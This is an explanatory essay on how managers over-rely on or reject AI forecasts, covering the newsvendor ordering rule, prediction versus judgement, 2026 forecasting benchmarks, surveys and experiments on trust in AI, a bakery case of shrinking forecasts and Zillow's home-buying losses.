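# Over-reliance on AI forecasts in managerial decisions, and the social and cultural consequences it can hide

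## What a forecast supplies and what a decision also needs

An AI forecast is a model's estimate of what is likely to happen, based on patterns in past data. Managers use such forecasts to decide how much stock to buy, how many people to put on a shift, which loan applications to accept and which films or products to back. The forecasts are often good, and often better than the managers' own unaided predictions. Over-reliance means giving a forecast more weight than its accuracy or relevance to the decision warrants. This can harm people who never see the forecast. The consequences can be social, affecting people's income, health, family life, standing or community, or cultural, affecting shared practices, languages, places, works and identities.

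### The parts of a forecast

Every forecasting model has a target variable, the measured quantity that its builders set it to predict. For a supermarket, this might be the number of loaves that the tills will record tomorrow. But the manager wants to know how many loaves customers will want, and the two numbers differ when the shelf is empty by noon. Till sales are a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about. Some proxy is unavoidable because nobody can record a want directly. However, the firm also tests its model against till sales, so the tests don't show the gap between what customers bought and what they wanted.

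A self-fulfilling forecast helps bring about the outcome it predicts, and so appears accurate. For example, a shop that expects to sell 60 loaves might bake 60, run out at noon and record sales of 60, no matter how many customers come in the afternoon.

Forecasts also differ in form. "Demand will be 100" is a single number. "Demand will be between 80 and 120, with every value equally likely" has the same midpoint but also shows how uncertain the forecast is. Forecasts that include probabilities can be tested for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, one groups the forecasts by probability and counts how many of the events in each group occurred. Ranges can be tested the same way, since an 80% range should contain the outcome about eight times in ten.

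EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a very large check of this kind. Across about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, the crowd's probabilities generally matched the rates at which events occurred, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A forecaster can be right on average while giving probabilities that are too high for one group of cases and too low for another.

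Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help people decide which days to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster must also raise or lower the probability as the chance of rain changes from day to day.

### One forecast, two orders

Suppose a shop must order a perishable product once, before it knows how much customers will want. The forecast is the range above, with every value between 80 and 120 equally likely. Suppose also that nobody could improve on this forecast. Each missed sale costs the shop 4 in lost profit, and each leftover unit costs it 1. How many units should it order?

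Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must buy the day's papers in the morning and cannot sell them tomorrow. The way to solve it is to ask whether one more unit is worth having. Let F(q) be the probability that demand turns out no higher than q. If the shop already plans to order q, a further unit will sell with probability 1 − F(q), which saves the cost of a shortage. With probability F(q) it will sit on the shelf, which adds the cost of a leftover. The further unit pays for itself as long as

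shortage cost × (1 − F(q)) > leftover cost × F(q).

As q rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The shop should stop where the two are equal, and rearranging gives

F(q) = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + leftover cost).

With costs of 4 and 1, the ratio is 4/5, so the best order is the 80th percentile of demand, the quantity that demand will not exceed four times out of five. The range runs from 80 to 120 units, so the order is 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 112.

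Now let the owner decide that a leftover really costs 4. Perhaps the council charges for disposal, or perhaps she dislikes throwing food away and will give up some profit to do less of it. The ratio becomes 4/8, the best order is the 50th percentile, and the answer is 100. The forecast never changed. The average results of the two orders are these:

| Order | Missed sales | Leftovers | Total cost if a leftover costs 1 | Total cost if a leftover costs 4 |
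|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| 112 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 16.0 | 54.4 |

Two people may agree completely about demand but disagree about whether to order 112 or 100, and more sales data won't settle that disagreement. A manager who had only the single number 100 could not have done the calculation. She would probably order 100, and if each leftover cost 1, her average loss would be 25 when it could have been 16.

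Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, state the same rule in terms of prices. The shortage cost is the selling price minus the purchase price, and the leftover cost is the purchase price minus what the shop can recover on an unsold unit. They also prove that decision-makers order less if they attach an extra penalty to each unsold unit (the owner's is 3 in the example) and more if they attach one to each missed sale.

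They mainly wanted to know what people actually do. In one of their two experiments, they asked 34 MBA students at Duke University to make 30 orders for an imaginary product, the "wodget", which sold for 12 francs and was worthless afterwards. Demand was equally likely to take any value from 1 to 300, and the students knew this, so they had as good a forecast as anyone could have. The most profitable order was 225 when a wodget cost 3 francs and 75 when it cost 9. Across the two experiments, people ordered too few of the high-profit product and too many of the low-profit one. Dislike of waste cannot explain this, since it would have lowered both orders. The pattern fits people who start from average demand and adjust too little, and also people who want their order to turn out close to actual demand. Feedback and training did not correct it.

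A preregistered replication under the same title, *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, with Cornell University as its main site, reproduced the result in full. Practice may help more than the original experiments suggested. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes later work by Deck in which, according to its title, experience minimises the pull towards the average.

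So people can have a faultless forecast and still make a bad decision, and a machine can make a better one. Schweitzer and Cachon cite a 1996 study by Fisher and Raman, whose ordering algorithm raised a fashion manufacturer's profits by about 60% over its managers' unassisted decisions. Anyone who worries about over-reliance has to take that gain into account. But the algorithm applied the newsvendor rule, which can't produce an order until someone supplies the cost of a shortage and the cost of leftover stock.

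### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives this division of labour its usual names, prediction and judgement. Prediction provides information about the state of the world, while judgement is the work of finding out what each action would be worth in each state. In the paper's notation, a decision-maker picks an action x and receives a payoff u(x, θ), where θ is the uncertain state, such as tomorrow's demand. A prediction refines the probabilities of the different values of θ but does not change u. Textbook decision theory takes u as given, but in this paper a person must spend time and effort to discover it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write that this "is not a prediction problem".

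Card fraud is one example. A bank that knew for certain which transactions were legitimate would approve those and refuse the rest. When it is uncertain, it also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to let a thief through, and a fraud probability contains neither figure. In an example from radiology, a model gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant, and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Whether to perform a biopsy depends on the value of a biopsy, and of doing nothing, in each of those cases.

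In the chapter's simplest model, even a perfect prediction doesn't help without judgement. There are two possible states, a safe action with a known payoff, and a risky action that may turn out better or worse than the safe one. As an invented example, suppose the safe action has a payoff of 5 and the two states are equally likely. In each state, the risky action has a payoff of either 8 or 0, with even odds until someone does the work of judgement to find out which. A decision-maker with neither prediction nor judgement expects 4 from the risky action, so she takes the safe 5. With a perfect prediction alone, she knows which state is coming but not whether the risky action is good in it, so she still takes the 5. With judgement alone, she can expect 5.75, assuming that judging doesn't reduce her payoff, because she will sometimes discover that the risky action is good in both states. With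 both prediction and judgement, she can expect 6.5.

The result depends on its assumptions, especially that the safe action is the better choice until someone learns more. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that only people can judge payoffs, because an AI had no way to work out a payoff function that resides with humans. That assumption is somewhat dated, since a current model could make a reasonable guess at a shop's disposal charges, and perhaps at its owner's preferences too. It is less clear that a guess could settle how much she ought to mind waste, and someone would still have to decide whether to adopt any figure the model proposed.

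A decision also needs a set of actions to choose from, which *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) includes in its summary of the economists' view. A forecast of demand for bread doesn't list options such as baking twice a day or selling the last loaves at half price after five o'clock, though either might work better than baking 100 or 112 loaves.

The later cases require a slightly broader definition of judgement than the economists' version. Here it means deciding what outcomes are worth, which claims people have, and whether the forecast fits the case at hand. The last of these can be a practical question that has nothing to do with values. For example, a manager has a reason to set aside Thursday's forecast if the model was trained on ordinary weeks and she knows that roadworks will block the street that day.

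### Errors of accuracy and errors of relevance

Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of accuracy, a manager trusts a forecast that is not accurate enough for the decision. The shop plans for demand between 80 and 120 when the true range is 60 to 90, and throws away the surplus. In an error of relevance, the forecast may be excellent, but the manager uses it to settle a question it does not cover. The shop orders 100 because the forecast is 100, and nobody has asked what a missed sale or a leftover costs.

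Lending shows the difference at a larger scale. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) distinguishes evaluating a predictor from authorising a policy that uses its predictions to allocate credit. Drawing on a 2022 study of machine learning in credit markets by Fuster and colleagues, the paper argues that better prediction should not be assumed to benefit every group of borrowers. A bank could therefore test its default model thoroughly, find it better than the old one, and still have to decide who should get loans.

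Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is easy to confuse with over-reliance. It often leads to over-reliance, but either can occur without the other. A manager may check a forecast carefully, conclude that it is accurate, and still over-rely on it by using it to settle questions it does not address. Another may accept a forecast without checking it and, by luck, give it no more weight than it deserves.

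Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a model's output even when it is more accurate than people, typically after seeing it err. An override, a person's decision to depart from the model's output, is not necessarily a sign of aversion. The owner who orders 100 when her software recommends 112, because she gives more weight to avoiding waste, has still accepted the forecast completely. The next section covers surveys and experiments on how often managers defer to models and how often they reject them.

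### How accurate AI forecasters are in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast public events about as accurately as expert human forecasters. The newest results come from Metaculus, a forecasting platform where automated forecasters (bots) compete against people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. The p-value was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

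ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, provides similar evidence. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research identified as unusually accurate. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events and give less advantage to a machine that can look up large amounts of data.

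Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best specialised AI 68.8, while an ordinary human forecast averages 62.8. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who gave every event a 50% chance would score 50. Harford explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by assigning a probability of 68.9% to each event on a list that all happened, and 31.1% to each event on another list, none of which happened. The best AI therefore matches expert forecasters who are themselves far from certain.

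ForecastBench's makers acknowledge that its comparison is weakened by relying on a statistical adjustment, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer different questions now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but the objection is fair. It does not apply, however, to the Metaculus results, where current professionals face current bots, or to the Metaculus Cup, an open competition in which AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, though a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

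A manager should be cautious about assuming that her own system is this good. The Metaculus figure is for the ten best bots, and Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Four of the ten professionals individually outranked every bot. By Harford's figures, general-purpose language models without special tuning score a little over 61, slightly below an ordinary person. These contests also don't measure how well a retailer's software predicts demand for bread in a particular town. The retailer can find that out only from its own records.

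The contests also consist mainly of questions about what will happen. Managers more often need to know what will happen if they do something, such as cut a price or drop a product. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried such conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems then available did significantly worse on them. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought that the systems were still behind top superforecasters and that a proper measurement was some months away.

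Even a good conditional forecast may mislead, because the condition can be a symptom of something else. Suppose shops tend to cut prices when trade is already falling. A model may then correctly predict low sales when prices are cut, but a manager who concludes that the cuts cause the low sales will have reversed cause and effect. Alexander describes one possible remedy, which is to have an AI forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the action. At least one company tries something similar, but no studies yet show how well it works.

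### What greater accuracy changes

Better forecasts correct errors of accuracy more or less by definition. The amount of trust that was too much for a poor forecast is about right for a good one. A manager could in principle keep trusting the forecasts too much by increasing that trust with each improvement, but the room for excess trust shrinks as the forecasts approach the truth.

How greater accuracy affects errors of relevance depends on the decision. If the shop's forecast narrows from 80–120 to 98–102, the owner who prices a leftover at 1 should order about 101 and the owner who prices it at 4 should order 100, so they almost agree. With perfect foresight, both would order exactly what customers wanted. When judgement consists only of weighing one kind of mistake against another, greater accuracy gradually makes it unnecessary, as it would for the bank if it knew which transactions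 were fraudulent.

Many decisions require more than an accurate forecast. Suppose a pharmacist knows for certain that she will sell two packs of a rare medicine next month, at a loss. To decide whether to stock them, she still has to weigh the loss against what the medicine is worth to two customers, and possibly against what she owes them. Moral arguments about the limits of prediction begin with that possible obligation.

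In such cases accuracy can make things worse, because a good record may lead people to trust the forecaster on questions where it has not earned that trust. A manager who has watched a system be right for two years has less and less reason to query its numbers, and those queries were perhaps the only time anyone discussed the decision. Harford argues that scenario planning is valuable partly because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think. A firm that just buys a forecast misses that discussion. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) shows in a model that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have made the decision better. Experiments are needed to test whether real managers behave this way.

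If they do, the forecaster's record will not show it, because calibration checks and accuracy scores compare probabilities with outcomes and do not include payoffs. The shop's software could pass every test for years while its standing order stayed at 112. An owner who would rather have ordered 100 would keep throwing away an average of 12.8 units per order instead of 5.

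## Why managers follow AI forecasts: surveys and experiments

Managers give AI too much weight in some settings and too little in others. Many report trusting it more than they trust themselves, and experiments suggest some reasons, including pay, time pressure and a belief that the machine can already predict what people will do. But in many recorded cases, managers have changed a forecast and made it worse.

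### How much managers trust AI

In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who used AI in their jobs at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of staff who managed nobody.

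The sample included 503 executives, 1,547 managers and 2,952 other staff. Even if Charter chose respondents at random, the executives' figure could easily be four points too high or too low, so the small difference between executives and managers means little. The gap between those two groups and other staff is much too large to be due to chance.

Peck points out that Charter measured stated trust, not whether executives follow AI's advice in important decisions. The survey also left out people who don't use AI, who presumably trust it less. It asked about AI in general, which most office workers probably take to mean a chat assistant, not a demand forecast. Some of this trust may be deserved. An executive who knows that the software usually predicts sales better than she does should trust it more than herself, at least about sales.

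Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, reports that 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubted. The two answers are compatible, because an executive may check an output, doubt it and use it anyway. Without the underlying percentages, it is hard to know how common using doubted outputs is, since 10% against 3% would give the same ratio as 66% against 20%.

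Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, thinks executives do this because they are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. He also suggests that AI is good at the summaries leaders need but has gaps in the specifics workers deal with, and that leaders feel pressure to move fast and have all the answers. These are plausible guesses, and they would have different remedies.

International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026) reports that senior leaders were more than twice as likely as workers to favour AI over advice from a knowledgeable colleague. In the same survey, 36% of AI users said they had concealed their use of it from a manager, colleague or client. Such concealment makes it harder for a manager to get an independent opinion. If she asks two analysts whether a sales forecast looks right, and both consult the same model without telling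 her, she learns very little from their agreement.

In a smaller British survey of 200 business leaders by the market research agency 3Gem, 62% said they used AI to make most decisions, and 70% said they second-guessed their own ideas when AI's recommendations conflicted with them, according to Futurism. Second-guessing isn't necessarily over-reliance, because leaders would also second-guess themselves if a good human adviser disagreed.

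### Bonuses for following the machine

A manager may follow a forecast she doesn't believe because the people who set her pay prefer that she follow it. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (January 2025) describes a laboratory experiment that tested this, by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam of ESMT Berlin and the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management. Decision-makers received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Participants playing managers then set the decision-makers' bonuses. Some of these managers could see all of the recommendations, some only one and some none.

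According to the researchers' press release, distributed by ResponseSource, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who had departed from the AI's advice, even when doing so led to a better outcome. Fear of this penalty led decision-makers to follow the AI when they could have done better themselves. The press release doesn't include the number of participants or the size of the penalty, and it offers the paper only on request. It is also unclear whether the people playing managers had management experience. The experiment is therefore evidence that such a penalty can arise, but it doesn't show how large or common the penalty is in real firms.

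Even a moderate penalty can change decisions. As an invented example, suppose a clothing buyer must choose between two coats for the winter range, and only one of them will sell. The AI recommends one and she prefers the other. She gets a bonus of 100 if her choice sells and nothing if it doesn't, but her boss deducts 30 from the bonus of anyone who rejected the AI's advice. Let p be the probability, in her opinion, that her own favourite is the one that will sell. Following the AI is worth 100 × (1 − p) to her on average, and rejecting its advice is worth 70 × p. She should reject the advice only if

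70 × p > 100 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be above 100/170, or about 59%. Without the deduction, anything above 50% would be enough. So whenever she is between 50% and 59% sure of her own favourite, she will pick the coat that she thinks is less likely to sell. If the deduction were 60, she would need to be 71% sure.

This buyer already knows the AI's weaknesses, so a course on them wouldn't change her behaviour. Her boss would have to stop penalising overrides that she had good reason to make. A firm can create similar pressure by tying staff targets to a forecast, as happened at an American healthcare company discussed later.

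Incentives can also lead workers to override an algorithm. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who make forecasts using an algorithm and their own private information. Low-skill workers should always follow the algorithm because their information is worse than the algorithm's, while high-skill workers have better information and should sometimes override it. Overriding can therefore look like a sign of skill, so low-skill workers also do it to protect their reputations.

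Staff will override AI forecasts too often if their boss sees overriding as a sign of expertise, and too rarely if she sees it as disobedience. Weitzner's result comes from a mathematical model and the bonus experiment took place in a laboratory, so it remains unclear which reaction is more common in firms.

### Boxes filled by a prediction

People may also defer to an AI because they believe it has predicted their behaviour. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment in decision theory.

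In the main task, each participant could take two boxes or only one of them. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the participant would take both. Participants didn't know the prediction, but they knew that it was final and that nothing they did could change what was in the box. These were the possible payments:

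| Participant's choice | AI predicted Box B only | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Box B only | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more in each column, so someone who considers only what her choice can cause will take both. But she might instead reason that a good predictor will have foreseen her choice, so people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it, while people who take both usually end up with $1. The first way of thinking is called causal reasoning and the second evidential reasoning. Philosophers have argued about which is right since the 1960s.

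For comparison, other participants faced the same boxes, but a random device determined what went into Box B. In the first study, 41 of 100 people in the AI group took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 in the random group. In the second, with 601 people, 45.0% and 42.0% did so in two AI groups, compared with 15.3% in each of two random groups. One of the AI groups had first chatted with a bot that asked personal questions and ended by claiming to know what they would do next. The chat made no significant difference, so describing the predictor as an AI system was enough to make more people take only Box B.

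Across both studies, the AI's presence multiplied the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds are the number of people who gave it up divided by the number who didn't. Naito and Shirado calculate that giving up the dollar reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. About 43% of people in the AI groups gave it up. The range is wide because the dollar is a quarter of the $4 available when Box B is full and all of the $1 available when it is empty. These losses are relative to a group in which everyone takes both boxes, but around 18% of people in the random groups also gave up the dollar, so the AI caused only part of the loss.

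Naito and Shirado say evidential reasoning can justify taking only Box B if the predictor is accurate enough, so they don't call the choice irrational. If the AI is right with probability p, an evidential reasoner expects 3p dollars from Box B alone and p + 4(1 − p) from both boxes, so Box B alone is better when p is above two thirds. People in the second study's AI groups had no information about the AI's record, and on average they thought it would be right about 62% or 63% of the time, slightly below that threshold. Those who took only Box B had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy to those who took both, so these beliefs alone don't explain who gave up the dollar.

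Predictions by human experts also have this effect. In the third study, 303 people read three short stories with the same structure. In one, a job applicant has interviewed at a company that makes offers only to candidates it expects not to interview elsewhere. The company has already made its final decision when an equally attractive company invites the applicant to an interview, so turning down the invitation can't improve the applicant's chances at the first company. Across the stories, people made this kind of pointless sacrifice in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had. The human experts had a somewhat larger effect than the AI, at least in stories where participants had no money at stake.

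In the fourth study, 201 people played the box game for five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI predicted "Box B only" every time for about half of them and "both boxes" every time for the others. The first group's behaviour hardly changed, but in the second group the share taking only Box B fell to 30.6% over the five rounds. This raised the AI's overall accuracy from 50.7% to 59.2%.

This is an unusually clear example of a self-fulfilling forecast. People in the second group kept finding Box B empty, so they had a good reason to take the certain dollar as well, which made the prediction come true whether or not they believed in the AI. Anyone who looked only at the AI's accuracy might wrongly think it had learned something about these people, who had in fact learned what to expect from it.

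The participants were in the position of staff, customers or job applicants whose behaviour someone else is predicting, not of managers deciding how much weight to give a forecast. The AI in the box games also made no real predictions. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about why managers defer to demand forecasts, but they do give managers a reason to be careful when forecasting people's behaviour. For example, a prediction about which applicants will look elsewhere may change what those applicants do if they know about it.

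### Time pressure and having to explain a decision

A paper published online by the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026 proposes that a manager's working conditions determine whether AI weakens or strengthens her judgement (described in Nordqvist, 2026, *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*). The researchers, from four universities in Britain, the United States and Switzerland, built a theoretical model but did not test it on managers.

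The model is about what academics call managerial phronesis, which the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* describes as the practical wisdom managers develop through experience, reflection and dealing with people. A manager with a deadline has a strong incentive to ask an AI for a quick recommendation and move on. She finishes sooner, but may not gather information herself, ask colleagues for different views or examine why the recommendation seems sensible. If this happens often, she gets less practice at forming her own view and may gradually become worse at it.

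In the model's other path, the manager knows that she will have to justify the decision to colleagues, employees, customers or a regulator. This gives her a reason to question the AI's answer and compare it with direct evidence, which may improve her judgement. The model concerns generative AI, which can write a whole recommendation. The effect may be weaker for a single-number demand forecast, which leaves more of the thinking to the manager.

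Nordqvist cites a related 2025 survey in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. But the workers were describing their own behaviour, and the survey could not show whether confidence in the AI came before or after the drop in critical thinking.

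In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua comes closer to testing directly whether good AI makes people careless. He argues that as AI improves, the people overseeing it have more incentive to leave the work to it. In his experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 CVs with AI help, and those with better AI judged the candidates less accurately than those with worse AI. The study is older and covers only recruitment, but it supports the concern that an accurate system can lead people to stop checking it.

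Accountability probably improves judgement only when the person asking for an explanation will accept a good argument against the AI's advice. In the bonus experiment, decision-makers were accountable to managers who punished them for overriding the AI. Someone who answers to such a manager has little reason to examine the AI's advice, because having followed it is the safest explanation she can give.

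Managers may be affected even by advice they reject. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School asked 440 people to predict how much money another player had given them, then showed them a different figure labelled as an AI's estimate. Participants became less confident in their predictions, and the drop was larger among those who rejected the advice.

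The researchers had simply set the "AI" figure above or below each person's own prediction, and they had no comparison group that received no advice. Lower confidence may also have been reasonable, since people should usually be less sure when a competent adviser disagrees. How confidently chat assistants word their advice may matter too, as the next section discusses.

### Managers who reject forecasts

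Long before the Charter survey, researchers worried about the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* cites a 2015 study in which Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In *Algorithm appreciation*, however, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person across a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks. They also identified the conditions under which earlier experiments had found aversion. The two results are compatible, because people may start with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail.

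*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among demand planners, the people who prepare a company's sales forecasts. It combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People generally adjusted in the right direction, lowering forecasts that were too high and raising those that were too low. But they reacted more strongly to an error when it came from an AI system, even when a traditional model had performed identically. McKinley and colleagues think this is because people expect more from AI and are more disappointed when it fails.

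McKinley and colleagues also found that planners made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved. The planners were clearly not accepting every forecast unchanged. They may have responded more sensibly than Dell'Acqua's recruiters because they could soon compare each forecast with actual sales, while recruiters rarely learn how a rejected candidate would have performed. However, McKinley and colleagues' summary for practitioners gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to know how much harm the overreactions did.

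Supervisors don't always get the feedback they need to discover that a machine is better than they are. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* describes a theoretical model of this problem by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan. In their model, a person supervises a machine that makes recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy, but sometimes cannot see whether a recommendation was correct. Similarly, a shop manager who refused to stock a product that her software recommended would never find out how well it would have sold, so her doubts could last for years even if the software was usually right.

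Managers sometimes reject software's advice because their goals differ from those it was built to achieve. IESE, a business school, describes a trial at the fashion retailer Zara of software that recommended clearance prices. The software was designed to maximise revenue over the whole sale, which could mean smaller discounts at the start. Managers were used to weekly reports on remaining stock and to selling nearly all of it as soon as possible, so they tended to ignore the recommendations. In earlier research at a consumer electronics firm, managers overrode more than 80% of software recommendations.

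IESE attributes this behaviour to human bias. That is a reasonable explanation at Zara if the managers' only task was to maximise revenue and they were watching the wrong number. But if they had a good reason to clear the shelves quickly, such as needing space for new clothes, the flaw was in the software, which didn't account for that reason. A count of overrides doesn't distinguish between these cases.

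Personal relationships and workload also affect whether managers follow algorithms. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* covers an experiment in which 242 experienced managers could accept or reject an algorithm's adjustments to staff ratings. They followed it selectively, apparently to protect relationships at work. University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* describes a study of hotels whose managers struggled to adjust room prices because the software produced so many recommendations. Managers in such hotels may ignore some recommendations because they don't have time to read them.

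Studies that check whether overrides improve accuracy often find that they don't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines judges' bail decisions. When judges overrode an algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI working together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone, although results varied by task.

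These findings are a serious problem for the view that managers should simply trust AI less, because if most overrides make predictions worse, encouraging more of them will do harm. McKinley and colleagues recommend that planners step in only when they have information that the system lacks, such as news of a supplier strike or unusual weather. This is good advice for predicting sales, but it doesn't cover a manager who accepts the forecast and disagrees about what to do with it.

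### A bakery with smaller errors and falling sales

In *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, Fahse and Schmitt (2023) studied more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions, made over 69 months, at a bakery business that introduced an AI system for forecasting sales. Staff quickly started to rely on the system, and forecast errors fell. When people overrode it, errors rose. But the forecasts also became lower over time, and so did sales. Fahse and Schmitt attribute this to the system's objective of reducing forecast error and thus overproduction.

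An invented example shows how this could happen. Take the shop from the previous section, where customers want between 80 and 120 loaves a day, with every value equally likely. Suppose it bakes exactly what its software forecasts, and the software sets each month's forecast to the previous month's average sales. The shop starts by baking 100 loaves a day. The averages develop like this:

| Month | Loaves baked | Loaves sold | Missed sales | Gap between forecast and recorded sales |
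|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 92.2 | 90.3 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 90.3 | 89.0 | 11.0 | 1.3 |

Again, the tills don't record customers who come after the bread runs out, and on quiet days some loaves go unsold. So each month the shop sells fewer loaves on average than it bakes, and the next forecast is lower. Eventually the shop will bake 80 loaves a day and sell them all. The forecast will then match sales exactly, even though customers who would have bought an average of 20 more loaves a day leave without bread.

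Good forecasting software corrects for days when the shop sold out, so the bakery in the study may have had a different problem. The fall in sales also may not have hurt the business, since it presumably threw away less bread. Still, the study is a reason not to judge a system only by its forecast errors.

The same warning applies to judging staff who override the software. If leftovers cost little, a manager might follow the newsvendor rule and raise the software's figure of 100 to 112. A researcher who treats her order as a forecast will record a larger error, even though she made the better decision. Some of the bakery's overrides that looked harmful could have been good decisions like this one, although others were probably mistakes.

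### Zillow's home-buying losses

The American property website Zillow is often cited as a company that lost a lot of money by trusting an algorithm. In 2018 it began buying homes directly from owners to resell. This business, Zillow Offers, lost $421 million in the third quarter of 2021, and the company closed it. *When Strength Turns Into Weakness* (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024) reports that the chief executive, Rich Barton, mainly blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, writing that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Gudigantala and Mehrotra accept that the forecasts had problems, but they put much of the blame on managers.

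Zillow's well-known model, the Zestimate, estimated what a home was worth. In 2022 the company reported a median error of 2.4% for homes on the market and 7.49% for other homes. For a $400,000 home, these are errors of about $9,600 and $30,000, and half of all estimates were off by more. Zillow measured these errors by comparing sale prices with the Zestimate on the date of sale. But Zillow Offers needed to know what a home would sell for after repairs, on a future date that nobody could predict. Even a very accurate estimate of the home's current value would not have provided that price.

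A company that bases its offers on a model's estimates will tend to buy the homes the model has overvalued, because owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. This is true even if the model's errors cancel out across all homes.

Zillow was cautious at first, and had its pricing experts check the algorithm's figure and adjust it for market conditions. But in 2019 Barton became chief executive, and the company set a goal of $20 billion in annual revenue from the business within three to five years. To meet that goal, it would have had to buy and sell roughly 15,000 homes a quarter, compared with the 4,162 it bought in all of 2020.

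In early 2021 Zillow started an initiative called Project Ketchup to speed up its home purchases. It began using the Zestimate as its cash offer for some homes. It stopped letting its pricing experts change the algorithm's estimates and asked the experts to stop questioning them. Yet it sometimes raised its bids many thousands of dollars above the algorithm's price so that more owners would accept, a practice known inside the company as "offer calibration". Its purchases rose to 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third, when it sold only 3,032.

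Zillow's managers relied too much on the model when they removed the experts who might have noticed its errors, but they also departed from it by bidding above its recommended prices to reach a growth target. Even perfect estimates of home values would not have prevented this deliberate overbidding.

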